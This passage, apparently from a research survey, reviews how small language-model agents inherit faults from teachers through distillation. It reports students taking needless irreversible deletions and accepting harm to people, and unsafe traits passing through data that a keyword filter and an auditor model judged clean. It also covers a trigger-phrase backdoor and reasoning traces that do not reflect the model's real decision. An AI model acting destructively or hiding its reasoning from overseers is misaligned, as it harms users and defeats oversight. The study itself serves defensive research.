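On-policy distillation addresses the coverage problem directly because the teacher gives its training signal at the states the student reaches. If the student moves the backup folder to the trash, the teacher's response at the next step might be to restore it, and the student learns from that response.

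Reaching the right states is not quite enough, because the student could still learn to choose actions only when they follow the teacher's reasoning. The extra term in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* solves this problem by scoring actions after the student's own reasoning. That reasoning comes from the same source in training and at run time, so *C* is close to 1. The student's reasoning changes as it learns, so *C* stays close to 1 only if the runs are recent. The method collects new runs in every round of training.

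On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the student completed 43.5% of the tasks without the added term. Imitating the teacher's action after the student's own reasoning raised this to 52.4%, and the full method, which also trains the student to avoid what the teacher would do with less information, reached 57.4%. Doubling the number of teacher queries in a standard on-policy method raised its success rate only from 43.5% to 46.7%. These results fit the coverage argument, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of using the student's reasoning instead of the teacher's.

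These tasks did not involve safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared on-policy safety training for chat models with training on texts prepared in advance. Both students started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and had the same teacher, a model of equal size that had learned safety from the beginning of its training. The on-policy student resisted attacks better and kept most of its general ability. The student trained on prepared texts could be less robust than a model given ordinary safety training without such a teacher. This is stronger evidence for on-policy training than Fu and colleagues' comparison, in which the teachers also differed, but it covers only the text a model writes, not an agent's actions.

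On-policy training does not necessarily teach a student to recover from its mistakes. On ALFWorld, agents often got stuck repeating actions that had no effect. Four existing on-policy methods raised the share of runs without this problem from 20% to between 60% and 64%. But once stuck, their students escaped between 19% and 50% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained student. The teacher also escaped only 47% of the time, so they could learn little from it about escaping. The harness-aware student escaped 60% of the time, helped by messages from the surrounding software that it was making no progress. A risk-reasoning teacher could have the same limitation if it avoids accidents well but handles them no better than the student once they happen.

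On-policy training covers the states that a student reaches while working on its training tasks, but an unseen task can lead to other states. Ordinary skill did carry over on ALFWorld, where a standard on-policy student completed 47% of the unseen tasks and 40% of the seen ones. Slutzky and colleagues found the same for their unsafe teacher, but they could infer little about the safe one from that result. They trained only on recorded demonstrations, so on-policy training might narrow the gap they found. On-policy training can also make students overconfident, which would matter for an agent that has to know when to ask.

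The remedy depends on the teacher giving good advice in situations it would not have got into itself, where teachers can be less reliable. For example, if the student has wrongly written that it confirmed a second copy of the backup, the teacher reads this as part of the history and may approve the deletion. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* reduces such errors by comparing the teacher's actions with the software's records, such as which objects the agent is holding, and dropping contradicted actions from the added term of the training loss. Without this check, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 50.8%. A record of the folders the agent had opened could similarly show that the claim about the backup was false. But the check catches only what the records contradict, and the student still learns to imitate rejected responses because they stay in the main part of the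 loss.

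## Experiments on teachers with known faults

A student that handles new tasks well may still have picked up unintended habits. For example, a teacher that tends to delete files when it could archive them might pass this tendency on, even through texts that never mention deletion. A stable tendency in a model's choices is called a disposition.

Researchers don't know in advance which dispositions an ordinary teacher has, so they train a teacher to have a particular fault. They use this teacher to produce data that look innocuous, train a student on those data, and measure the fault in the student. A control student learns from a similar teacher without the fault. If the first student shows the fault more often than the control, something in the data transmitted it.

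The idea comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and then had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired the preference, mainly when they started from the same base model as the teacher.

### A teacher that prefers to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, applied this design to agents. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account, until it strongly preferred to delete. They then had this teacher write 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files, listing directories and writing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "purge" and "clean".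 They trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the remaining plans.

The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The agent could delete things or terminate accounts, or it could archive, back up, suspend or flag them. The student's first real choice was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. In a second test, the agent's tool calls took effect, and it had up to eight turns in which it could look things up before acting. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these runs, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

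The planted fault does not explain all of this increase. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another, the format-matched control, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

| | First choice destructive, one turn | First choice destructive, several turns | Run ends in irreversible loss |
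|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the one-turn test, the student of the random-task teacher became far more destructive, although its teacher had no bias toward deletion. Dang and colleagues explain that all the fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans, which taught their students to commit to one action immediately, and acting without looking is sometimes destructive. In the second test, where the agents could investigate first, both controls returned almost to the untrained model's rate of destructive first choices, but the deletion teacher's student did not. The best estimate of the fault's own effect is therefore the difference between that student and the format-matched control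 in the second test, which is 20 points for first choices and about 23 for runs that end in a loss.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. In three runs with different random seeds, the student's first choice was destructive in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of one-turn trials. The second result is hardly worse than the format-matched control. The average is 35.5%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a developer who trained one student could have got a fairly safe one or a very dangerous one from the same procedure. Transfer also occurred when teacher and student were both larger, with 14 or 32 billion parameters. In an extra test in a realistic command-line environment, the fault appeared in only 2 of 26 tasks, and Dang and colleagues do not base their claim on this test.

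The students kept their other abilities, so an ordinary capability test would not reveal the problem. On the GSM8K mathematics test, for example, the student scored 73.2% and the untrained model 70.4%. The students also mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. When the prompt forbade destruction, nearly all of them acted destructively in 0–3% of trials, although one group reached 14.1%. The fault mainly appeared when the instructions left the choice open.

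### What the filter and the auditor missed

A keyword filter is crude, so Dang and colleagues added Qwen2.5-14B as an auditor. It read each remaining plan and rejected any that hinted at destroying or disposing of anything. In a small trial, it rejected all five destructive plans that contained none of the filtered words and accepted all three harmless ones. In the real data, it found one bad plan that the keyword filter had missed, which called a tool named purge_records.

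Removing that plan did not help. The average rate of destructive first choices was 35.5% before the audit and 41.8% after it. The whole increase came from the repetition that had contained the bad plan, where the student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Such a large change after the loss of one training example mostly shows how unstable the training is, not that the audit did harm. The auditor seems to have worked as intended, but the fault still got through because the individual plans contained nothing for it to flag.

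The deletion teacher's surviving plans used milder actions than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that simply copied them should have become more cautious.

The discarded plans revealed much more. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion teacher's plans in the three repetitions, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. A developer who saw that a teacher mentioned deletion or clean-up in most of its plans for reading files and writing reports would have good reason to stop using it.

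Repetitions that lost more of their plans to the filter also produced more destructive students. The one that lost 84% produced the most destructive student, and the one that lost 39% produced the least destructive. A teacher with a stronger bias probably loses more plans and passes on more of the fault. Or the filter itself may leak information, because the surviving prompts form a pattern that no single plan contains. Across ten sets of runs, the relationship was weaker and could be due to chance. The filter kept most of the data from the larger models, yet their students also became more destructive, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for transfer.

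Dang and colleagues could not find what carries the fault. They suggest that the training texts may not carry it at all, because training moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviour that the texts never express. If so, the fault should transfer less well to a student from another model family, whose weights do not correspond to the teacher's.

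The paper's own cross-family result doesn't settle this. After training on the Llama teacher's plans, three Qwen2.5-7B students made a destructive first choice in an average of 25.5% of one-turn trials, up from 16.2% before training. But their individual rates were 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one of them became much safer. The average increase of 9.3 points is also smaller than the 15.2-point increase the Llama student showed after training with the random-task teacher, which had no planted fault.

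### Correct answers from a harm-accepting teacher

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides better evidence for transfer between different models. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, with opposite endings for the two versions. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to go ahead. During training, the researchers also disturbed each model's internal activations toward the opposite ending to make the intended tendency robust.

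Both versions then answered science and engineering questions unrelated to safety. The researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher, including the unmodified one, had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each. Students of different teachers therefore trained on the same questions and only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals.

Tang and Yen tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between its operational goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often the students chose the option that avoided harm.

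| Student | Before training | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.0% | 51.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% |

The difference between the two faulted teachers' students was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 27.7 points. This model is older and smaller than the teacher and has a different base model, but it belongs to the same family. Granite and Ministral come from other companies, so their differences of about 23 and 15 points are the evidence of transfer across families. Repeating the training with two more seeds gave differences of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The results varied much less than in the deletion experiment, and the order of the students was the same every time.

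Granite and Ministral avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before, so a developer who compared them only with their untrained versions would conclude that the teacher was safe. However, an unmodified teacher would have raised Granite's score to 44.7% instead of 28.0%. Comparing a student with its untrained version, as Sun and colleagues did with Tri-Guard, measures the overall effect of training, but isolating a particular teacher's contribution requires a comparison with a student of another teacher.

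In the delivery scenario, the Granite students of both teachers wrote that faster routes would save money and that pedestrians could get hurt. The harm-accepting teacher's student treated the risk as acceptable because other companies already took it, while the other student gave priority to the duty to avoid injuries. A reader who checked only whether the analyses mentioned the right risks would have passed both, though this is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration.

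Transfer depended heavily on which teacher was paired with which student. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which differed almost as much as the two Qwen teachers did (27 points versus 31). The gap between their students was about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Ministral comes from the same company as these teachers, so a shared maker did not guarantee strong transfer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause of the weaker effect.

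The fault also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the Qwen2.5-7B students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers complied with 42% and 41% of such requests. A developer using only standard refusal tests would therefore have missed the difference on ManagerBench.

Some evidence suggests that the fault affects tool use. PropensityBench repeatedly blocks an agent's legitimate tool and offers a harmful alternative. When the alternative had an openly harmful name, Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher used it in 75% of scenarios in which they called any tool, compared with 68% for students of the harm-avoiding teacher. However, the benchmark counts unfinished runs as safe, and this difference would almost disappear if it counted them as failures.

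On-policy distillation, which helped with unfamiliar states, doesn't prevent students from learning such faults. When Tang and Yen used it with the same questions, students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher, by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite.

### Masking the tokens where teachers differ

Two teachers with different dispositions would write mostly the same answer to a chemistry question. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) called the tokens where two such teachers differ "divergence tokens" and found that they accounted for most of the transfer in number sequences. Tang and Yen looked for these tokens in their science answers. At each position, they gave both teachers the same preceding text and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. A position counted as divergent if the teacher that wrote the answer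 predicted the actual token and the other teacher predicted a different one.

About 2% of positions met this definition. Most of the tokens were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting marks, and none of the most frequent ones related to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's. Filtering out particular words would therefore be unsuitable, because the same word carries the signal in some places and not in others.

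The researchers then trained students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. As a control, they left out an equal number of random tokens. The table again shows how often each student avoided harm.

| Student | Tokens left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
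| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Compared with random masking, leaving out the divergence tokens removed 64% of the difference for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though they made up only 2% of the tokens. Leaving them out did not significantly change the students' accuracy on science questions.

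A smaller difference does not necessarily mean a safer student, though. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference shrank almost entirely because the harm-avoiding teacher's student became less careful, while the harm-accepting teacher's student improved by less than a point. Masking helped Granite more, raising its score with the harm-accepting teacher from 28.0% to 36.8%, but this was still below the 44.7% it reached with the unmodified teacher.

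*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) offers a reason why so few tokens matter. The study measured how much the likelihood of each token in a text changed when the model's prompt contained a bias instead of neutral instructions. On average, five tokens accounted for 71% of the total difference in texts from a model with a bias toward malicious responses, and 67% in texts from one with a preference for owls. This shows where the bias appears in the teacher's texts, but the masking experiments are better evidence of whether those five tokens are also responsible for most of what the student learns.

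Masking would be hard to use in practice. Tang and Yen could find the divergence tokens because they had built a second teacher with the opposite disposition. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a teacher has no such model to compare it with. Masking might also remove what the student is supposed to learn from a risk analysis. Two teachers with different dispositions toward deletion would differ most at the decision, so in the backup example the masked tokens might include "do not delete".

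### Rewriting and later training

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers with another model before training might remove a fault that depends on the teacher's choice of words. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students rewrite the answers, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm significantly more often. The difference was about 4 points when Ministral was both rewriter and student. It was about 27 points, almost the same as without rewriting, when Granite rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

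The rewriter can also add its own disposition. The unmodified teacher's original answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harm avoidance by 10 points, but the answers lowered it by 14.5 points after Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three untrained models, rewrote them. Experiments in which a student rewords its teacher's risk analyses, such as the matched experiment proposed earlier, therefore need a control for the rewording model.

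Another option is to correct the student after distillation. Tang and Yen tried ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 safe responses and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. For the latter, they used both general safety preferences and preferences about scenarios like those in ManagerBench. The table gives the percentage of ManagerBench scenarios in which the student avoided harm.

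| Later training | Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | Granite, unmodified teacher | Granite, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 31% | 45% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| General safety preferences | 52% | 39% | 73% | 66% |
| ManagerBench-style preferences | 54% | 39% | 63% | 55% |

Fine-tuning on safe responses made all four students much worse and raised the success rate of harmful requests on another benchmark to 60% or more. Training on a dataset labeled as safety data therefore does not necessarily make an agent's choices safer.

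Preference training helped, and for Granite it more than offset the teacher's fault. With preference training, the harm-accepting teacher's student reached 66%, compared with 45% for the unmodified teacher's student without it. Part of this gain came from general caution, since Granite also became less willing to accept property damage alone to finish its task (75% of such cases, down from 93%). For Qwen2.5-7B, preference training did not fully offset the fault, and in both models a significant difference between the teachers' students remained.

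The simplest remedy was to dilute the faulty data. When the unmodified teacher's answers replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 47% of scenarios, as often as with the unmodified teacher alone. Granite reached only 38% with half the answers replaced and needed three quarters replaced to catch up. Using several teachers could therefore limit the damage from a faulty one, if the others do not share its fault.

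### When the teacher is simply wrong

Teachers also make mistakes that nobody planted. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) measured whether students copy a teacher's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. They tested image and audio classifiers and very small language models that predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. None of these models writes reasoning or takes actions.

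The students learned partly from the correct answers and partly from the teacher's probabilities, as in Hinton's original method. Control students trained without the teacher. The researchers then measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the best control did, separately for cases the teacher got right and cases it got wrong. In the strongest language example, the distilled student's agreement was just over 2 points higher where the teacher was right and 10 points higher where it was wrong.

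This sounds worse than it is. A well-trained control usually gives the same answer as the teacher when the teacher is right, so agreement has much more room to rise when the teacher is wrong. The distilled students were also slightly more accurate than the same model trained without a teacher (58.1% compared with 57.4%), so most of the copied mistakes probably replaced other mistakes. That can happen here because there are 65 possible characters, and so many possible wrong answers. When an agent can only delete a folder or leave it, there is only one wrong answer, so a copied mistake either replaces a correct decision or is one the agent would have made anyway.

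The training loss explains why mistakes transfer. Let α be the weight on the teacher's probabilities and 1 − α the weight on the correct answers. For a wrong answer *k*, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score *z*ₖ for that answer is

∂L/∂*z*ₖ = p_S(*k*) − α p_T(*k*)

where p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. The slope is zero when the student gives the wrong answer α times the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and α is 0.9, training pushes the student toward 54%, and it will usually make the same mistake. With α at 0.5, it moves toward 30% and will usually be right.

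Mason-Williams and colleagues saw this pattern with a planted error. They trained a teacher on text in which every "the" had been changed to "tha". On clean prompts, controls that never learned from this teacher wrote "tha" about 106 times and "the" about 665 times. Students distilled with α at 0.1 wrote each word about as often as the controls did. Students wrote "tha" 199 times with α at 0.5 and 436 times with α at 0.9, close to the teacher's 454.

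A student that trains only on a teacher's risk analyses has no separate source of correct answers, which corresponds to α = 1. Discarding analyses whose decision contradicts a known answer gives the student some information about which decisions are correct. This filtering can't help when nobody knows the right answer, or when the judge that chooses which analyses to keep has the same blind spot as the teacher.

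One teacher, an image classifier that had fitted its training data almost perfectly, had little effect on its students because its probabilities on that data were nearly identical to the correct labels. Smaller students also copied their teachers less. When the researchers widened the student in the Shakespeare experiment from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, the rise in agreement with the teacher grew about 2.4-fold on correct answers and more than fivefold on mistakes. A small student's limited capacity may therefore keep it from copying some of its teacher's errors.

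Students can become teachers in turn, and nobody in these experiments followed a fault over several generations. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, propose a model borrowed from statistical physics for that case. It summarises a model's ability to tell ordinary requests from hazardous ones in one number,

*K* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)) + ln(*S*/(1 − *S*))

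where *R* is the share of ordinary requests it answers and *S* the share of hazardous ones it refuses. A *K* of 3.47, for example, allows a model to get 85% right on both, or to answer 95% of ordinary requests but refuse only 63% of hazardous ones. The theory predicts that repeated distillation brings *K* to a stable level, or down to zero if each student is too small. In some conditions, the ability survives only if the first teacher had enough of it. This is a hypothesis. Du and colleagues compared the formula for *K* with existing data from a model whose tendency to refuse had been varied, but they did not test the predictions about repeated distillation.

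### From planted faults to risk analyses

Researchers deliberately trained strong faults into the deletion and harm-accepting teachers. An ordinary teacher's bad habits are probably weaker and more mixed, and might transfer less. Dispositions that nobody planted may also matter, since the unmodified Qwen3-32B, which avoided harm in 51% of scenarios, raised all three students toward its own level. But students do not always move toward their teacher's level. The unmodified Mistral teacher avoided harm in 37% of scenarios, yet it lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 35% to 27%.

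The data also differed from risk analyses. They contained short plans for safe jobs or solutions to science problems, so any effect on dangerous decisions was indirect. A risk analysis discusses danger openly and ends in a decision. If a teacher underrates the loss of a backup, it will often write that judgment into the analysis, and the student will learn it by imitation. Faults could therefore transfer more strongly than in these experiments, but a filter could also detect more of them. Correct decisions in the training data might also counteract a hidden fault. Nobody has yet run a planted-fault experiment with risk analyses, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

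One result does suggest that visible training examples can teach good habits. In tasks where deletion was the correct response, the student of the format-matched teacher chose a reversible action 83% of the time, compared with 1% for the untrained model. This may be ordinary imitation, because Dang and colleagues had not filtered reversible actions out of the data. Since the agent should have deleted something in these tasks, the result also suggests that such training can make an agent too cautious.

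### Checking the teacher

These experiments are a good reason to test the teacher's behaviour before using its texts, as Dang and colleagues recommend. The tests should use ambiguous tasks in which the teacher may delete something but doesn't have to. In the backup case, the teacher should be able to ask the user, move the folder to another disk or delete it, and no instruction should tell it which to choose.

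The measured difference between the deletion teacher's student and the untrained Llama model depended heavily on the number of harmless alternatives. With only one alternative, the student chose the destructive action first in 83% of one-turn trials and the untrained model in 77%. With ten, the rates were 37% and 1.4%.

Detecting rare faults requires many test tasks. A teacher that deletes needlessly in 5% of ambiguous cases has a 36% chance of completing 20 independent cases without a needless deletion, but less than a 1% chance of completing 100. Even a large test can miss a fault that appears only in special circumstances. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to be destructive mainly when a trigger phrase was present. Its students did not inherit the fault, but the fault was weaker in that teacher, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

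Checking the outputs that the filter discards is a second test of the teachers that takes little extra work, since developers already have those outputs. They should count how many of each teacher's outputs the filter discards and why, and compare the counts between teachers on the same prompts. A high count does not prove that a teacher is faulty, but it should lead developers to examine the teacher more closely instead of collecting more data from it.

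Developers also need to test the student, because neither check shows how much of a fault will transfer. They should train at least one comparison student on another teacher's answers to the same prompts, and repeat the training with several seeds. In the deletion experiment, a developer who trained only the 8.8% student would have approved a procedure that produced a 59.8% student on another run.

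## Tests of whether the written reasoning guides the decision

A student can copy its teacher's decisions, including the bad ones, without using the analysis it writes beforehand. To test the third claim from the opening, that the student's decision depends on the content of its analysis, researchers have to change the analysis while keeping the situation the same, then see whether the decision changes. They have done this with chat models that refuse harmful requests and models that solve math problems, but apparently not yet with agents that learned risk analyses from a teacher.

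### Ways to intervene on the text

A trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. To test whether the trace guides the answer, researchers can hold it fixed and sample the answer several times, change part of it, or train a student on traces with scrambled content but intact form. The table shows how each test would apply to the backup folder, and the results expected from a student with judgment and from one that only reacts to phrasing.

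| Test | In the backup case | Judgment predicts | Mere phrasing predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the text, redraw the decision | Draw five decisions after one complete analysis | The same decision each time | The same decision each time |
| Change the wording | Begin with "I need to free 50 GB" instead of "The user is asking me to free 50 GB" | No change | The decision may flip |
| Change a fact | Replace "no sign of a second copy" with "an identical copy exists" | The student deletes the folder | The student still declines, because the rest sounds serious |
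| Scramble the training texts | Swap the remarks about copies between examples, but keep the decisions | The student gets worse at telling only copies from duplicates | Little change |
| Repeat the whole run | Draw eight analyses and decisions | The folder survives every time | The outcome varies with the wording of each analysis |

The test in the top row can only rule out that the student decides from the situation and ignores its own text. It can't show whether the decision depends on the judgment in that text or on its phrasing.

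Changing a fact in the written reasoning is the most direct test, but the result is hard to interpret. If testers add a claim that an identical copy exists, and nothing in the folder listing supports it, a careful agent should distrust the claim and would then appear to be ignoring its reasoning. Testers could instead edit a point that the listing leaves open, such as how much harm the loss would do.

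### Fixing the trace

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) applied the fixed-text test to four models. Each model received 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, wrote five traces for each request and gave five answers after each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

The logic of the test follows from a standard identity. For a state *s*, an analysis *z* and a decision *a*,

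Var(*a* | *s*) = E_z[ Var(*a* | *s*, *z*) ] + Var_z( E[*a* | *s*, *z*] )

The first term on the right is the variation that remains when the text is fixed, and the second is the variation due to the text. The traces here differ only because of random sampling, so the second term measures a causal effect. The table gives average standard deviations.

| Model | All answers to a request | Answers after the same trace |
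|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (distilled) | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reinforcement learning and safety training) | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Small samples explain part of each drop. If a model complies once in 25 answers, the overall figure is 0.20 and the average within traces is 0.08, even if the trace had no effect. But GPT-OSS-20B's drop is too large for small samples to explain, as are the drops for some individual requests. For a request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model refused ten times out of ten after three of its traces and complied ten times out of ten after the other two.

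So the text matters, but a complete trace often contains the decision as well as the reasons. If a student writes "I will not delete it" and then leaves the folder alone, its action follows from its text, but the remark about the missing second copy may not have affected the action. Actions do not always follow from the text either, since the agents in *SEAM* noted a danger and then caused it anyway.

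### Decisions in the opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace the decision forms by cutting traces off after each sentence and having the model write ten new continuations from that point. For each model, they chose 32 requests whose outcome depended strongly on the trace. The outcome was often settled after a single sentence in the distilled Llama model, but was settled gradually over the whole trace in GPT-OSS-20B.

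The researchers then started the Llama model's reasoning trace with different sentences for the same request. When the trace began with the statement that "someone is asking me" how to commit identity theft, the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.00. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the score was 0.98.

The published examples cover six requests and 28 openings, most of which fit this pattern. In nine openings, someone "is asking" for something, and their average score is 0.01. Thirteen take on the task in the first person without mentioning anyone else, and these average 0.80. For the distilled Qwen-7B model, which had the same teacher, the same two groups average 0.05 and 0.90.

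The two openings differ in meaning, since one presents a request to assess and the other a problem to solve, but they don't differ in any facts about harm. If a student kept the backup folder after one opening and deleted it after the other, it would not be relying on its later remarks about copies.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models may have inherited the pattern from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1, though they did not test the teacher. Alternatively, many models might respond to these openings in the same way. Giving the same openings to a student of a different teacher would help distinguish between these explanations.

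They also conjecture that distillation in general may teach a student "the form of deliberation without its full function", because a student that imitates traces never has to discover which reasoning leads to good results. The contrast between the two models fits this idea but doesn't establish it. GPT-OSS-20B is larger, comes from a different family and had explicit safety training, whereas no such training is documented for the distilled Llama model. GPT-OSS-20B also learned partly by imitating safety reasoning, before reinforcement learning. A fair test would train one base model on one set of traces and compare it before and after reinforcement learning.

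If the conjecture is right, giving extra weight to the opening words in training, as Dai and colleagues did, could make the problem worse.

### Text written after the answer is settled

Another way to look for decorative reasoning is to read the model's internal activations while it writes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated at each step how strongly a model was already committed to the correct answer, and compared this with whether the model had written that answer yet. Across nine models and seven reasoning benchmarks, the two matched at only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the model's internal answer had already stabilised while it was still writing out its deliberation.

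The researchers report that the committed answer never changed during such steps, but they identified the steps partly by how little the internal answer changed, so this result is less informative than it sounds. They got better evidence by replacing the text at these steps. Accuracy then fell by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance.

In three pairs of models in the study, both models share a base model but only one went through DeepSeek's distillation pipeline. Distillation had no consistent effect on the share of matching steps. The share was almost the same with and without distillation at 7 billion parameters (72% for both), higher with it at 14 billion (56% versus 50%) and lower with it at 32 billion (56% versus 66%).

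Reasoning that an agent writes after it has decided can still be accurate. An agent might recognise at once that it should keep the backup folder, then give the correct reason. Someone reading the analysis needs to know whether the agent would have decided differently if the folder had a duplicate, and they can't tell that from when the agent made its decision.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that text inserted into a model's reasoning can also change its answer. Researchers placed hints in the traces of three models and counted how often an expected element still appeared in the answer, with 100 answers to each of 50 questions. The models did not acknowledge that the hints had shaped their answers. A student's later explanation of why it deleted a folder may therefore leave out the sentence in its risk analysis that led it to do so.

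Distillation changes a model's internal processing as well as its vocabulary. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) ranked the sentences of the same traces by how much attention each received inside a student and inside its teacher. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on one dataset and from 0.67 to 0.71 on another. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* found internal features specific to distilled models, which researchers could use to make the models deliberate more or less. These results come from general reasoning and don't show that the student uses its analysis to judge harm.

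### Safe in most samples but not all

A student model may identify an action as dangerous and still sometimes take it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models on safety reasoning from seven teachers, using OpenAI's deliberative alignment method. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses often contained safety reasoning too, so including it did not ensure a safe response.

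This suggests that some failures come from using knowledge unreliably rather than lacking it. Reliability matters more for an agent, which acts on one sample, than for someone who can compare eight drafts. A student that preserves the only copy of a backup in seven out of eight samples has a 74% chance of destroying at least one of ten such backups.

A safe majority does not prove that the student understands the danger, because a student that refuses 60% of all requests, harmful or not, would also produce one. To check for this in the backup case, testers would also need to sample eight decisions about a folder with a confirmed duplicate.

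Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe responses to the original model, meaning the student before safety training. When a response was unsafe, the trained student's next-token probabilities and internal activations tended to be closer to the original model's. As a remedy, they draw eight responses and pick the one whose activations least resemble the original model's. The table shows the average relative change compared with drawing one response, so a fall from 40% to 30% would count as −25%.

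| | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Mathematics score | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −28% | −31% | −35% | −8% | −11% |
| After further reinforcement learning | −22% | −35% | −48% | −5% | −10% |

Picking a response at random had almost no effect on fine-tuned students, so the benefit comes from how the response is chosen, not from drawing more responses. The loss of ability is larger than the "minimal" one the abstract describes. The remedy also made little difference against an attacker who kept revising the request. Safety training had already reduced that attacker's success from 88% to 68% on one student and from 68% to 18% on another. The remedy lowered the first rate only to 66% and left the second at 18%.

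On ordinary instruction-tuned models, the same remedy barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore suspect that the instability is a by-product of teaching a model to reason. But a refusal with safety reasoning differs greatly from anything the original model would have written, so the measure may mostly detect refusals. In an agent, it could favour the analysis that ends in a refusal to delete a folder, even when the duplicate is confirmed. Generating eight analyses before every action would also use up much of the saving from using a small student.

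### Form and content in the training texts

Researchers suspected that students learn style more than substance even before reasoning models existed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students did no better than before on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

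Training on one narrow task worked much better than broad imitation. About 6,000 synthetic examples of factual questions and answers considerably raised accuracy on that kind of question. Risk analysis is also a fairly narrow task, so it may still be teachable even though broad imitation failed.

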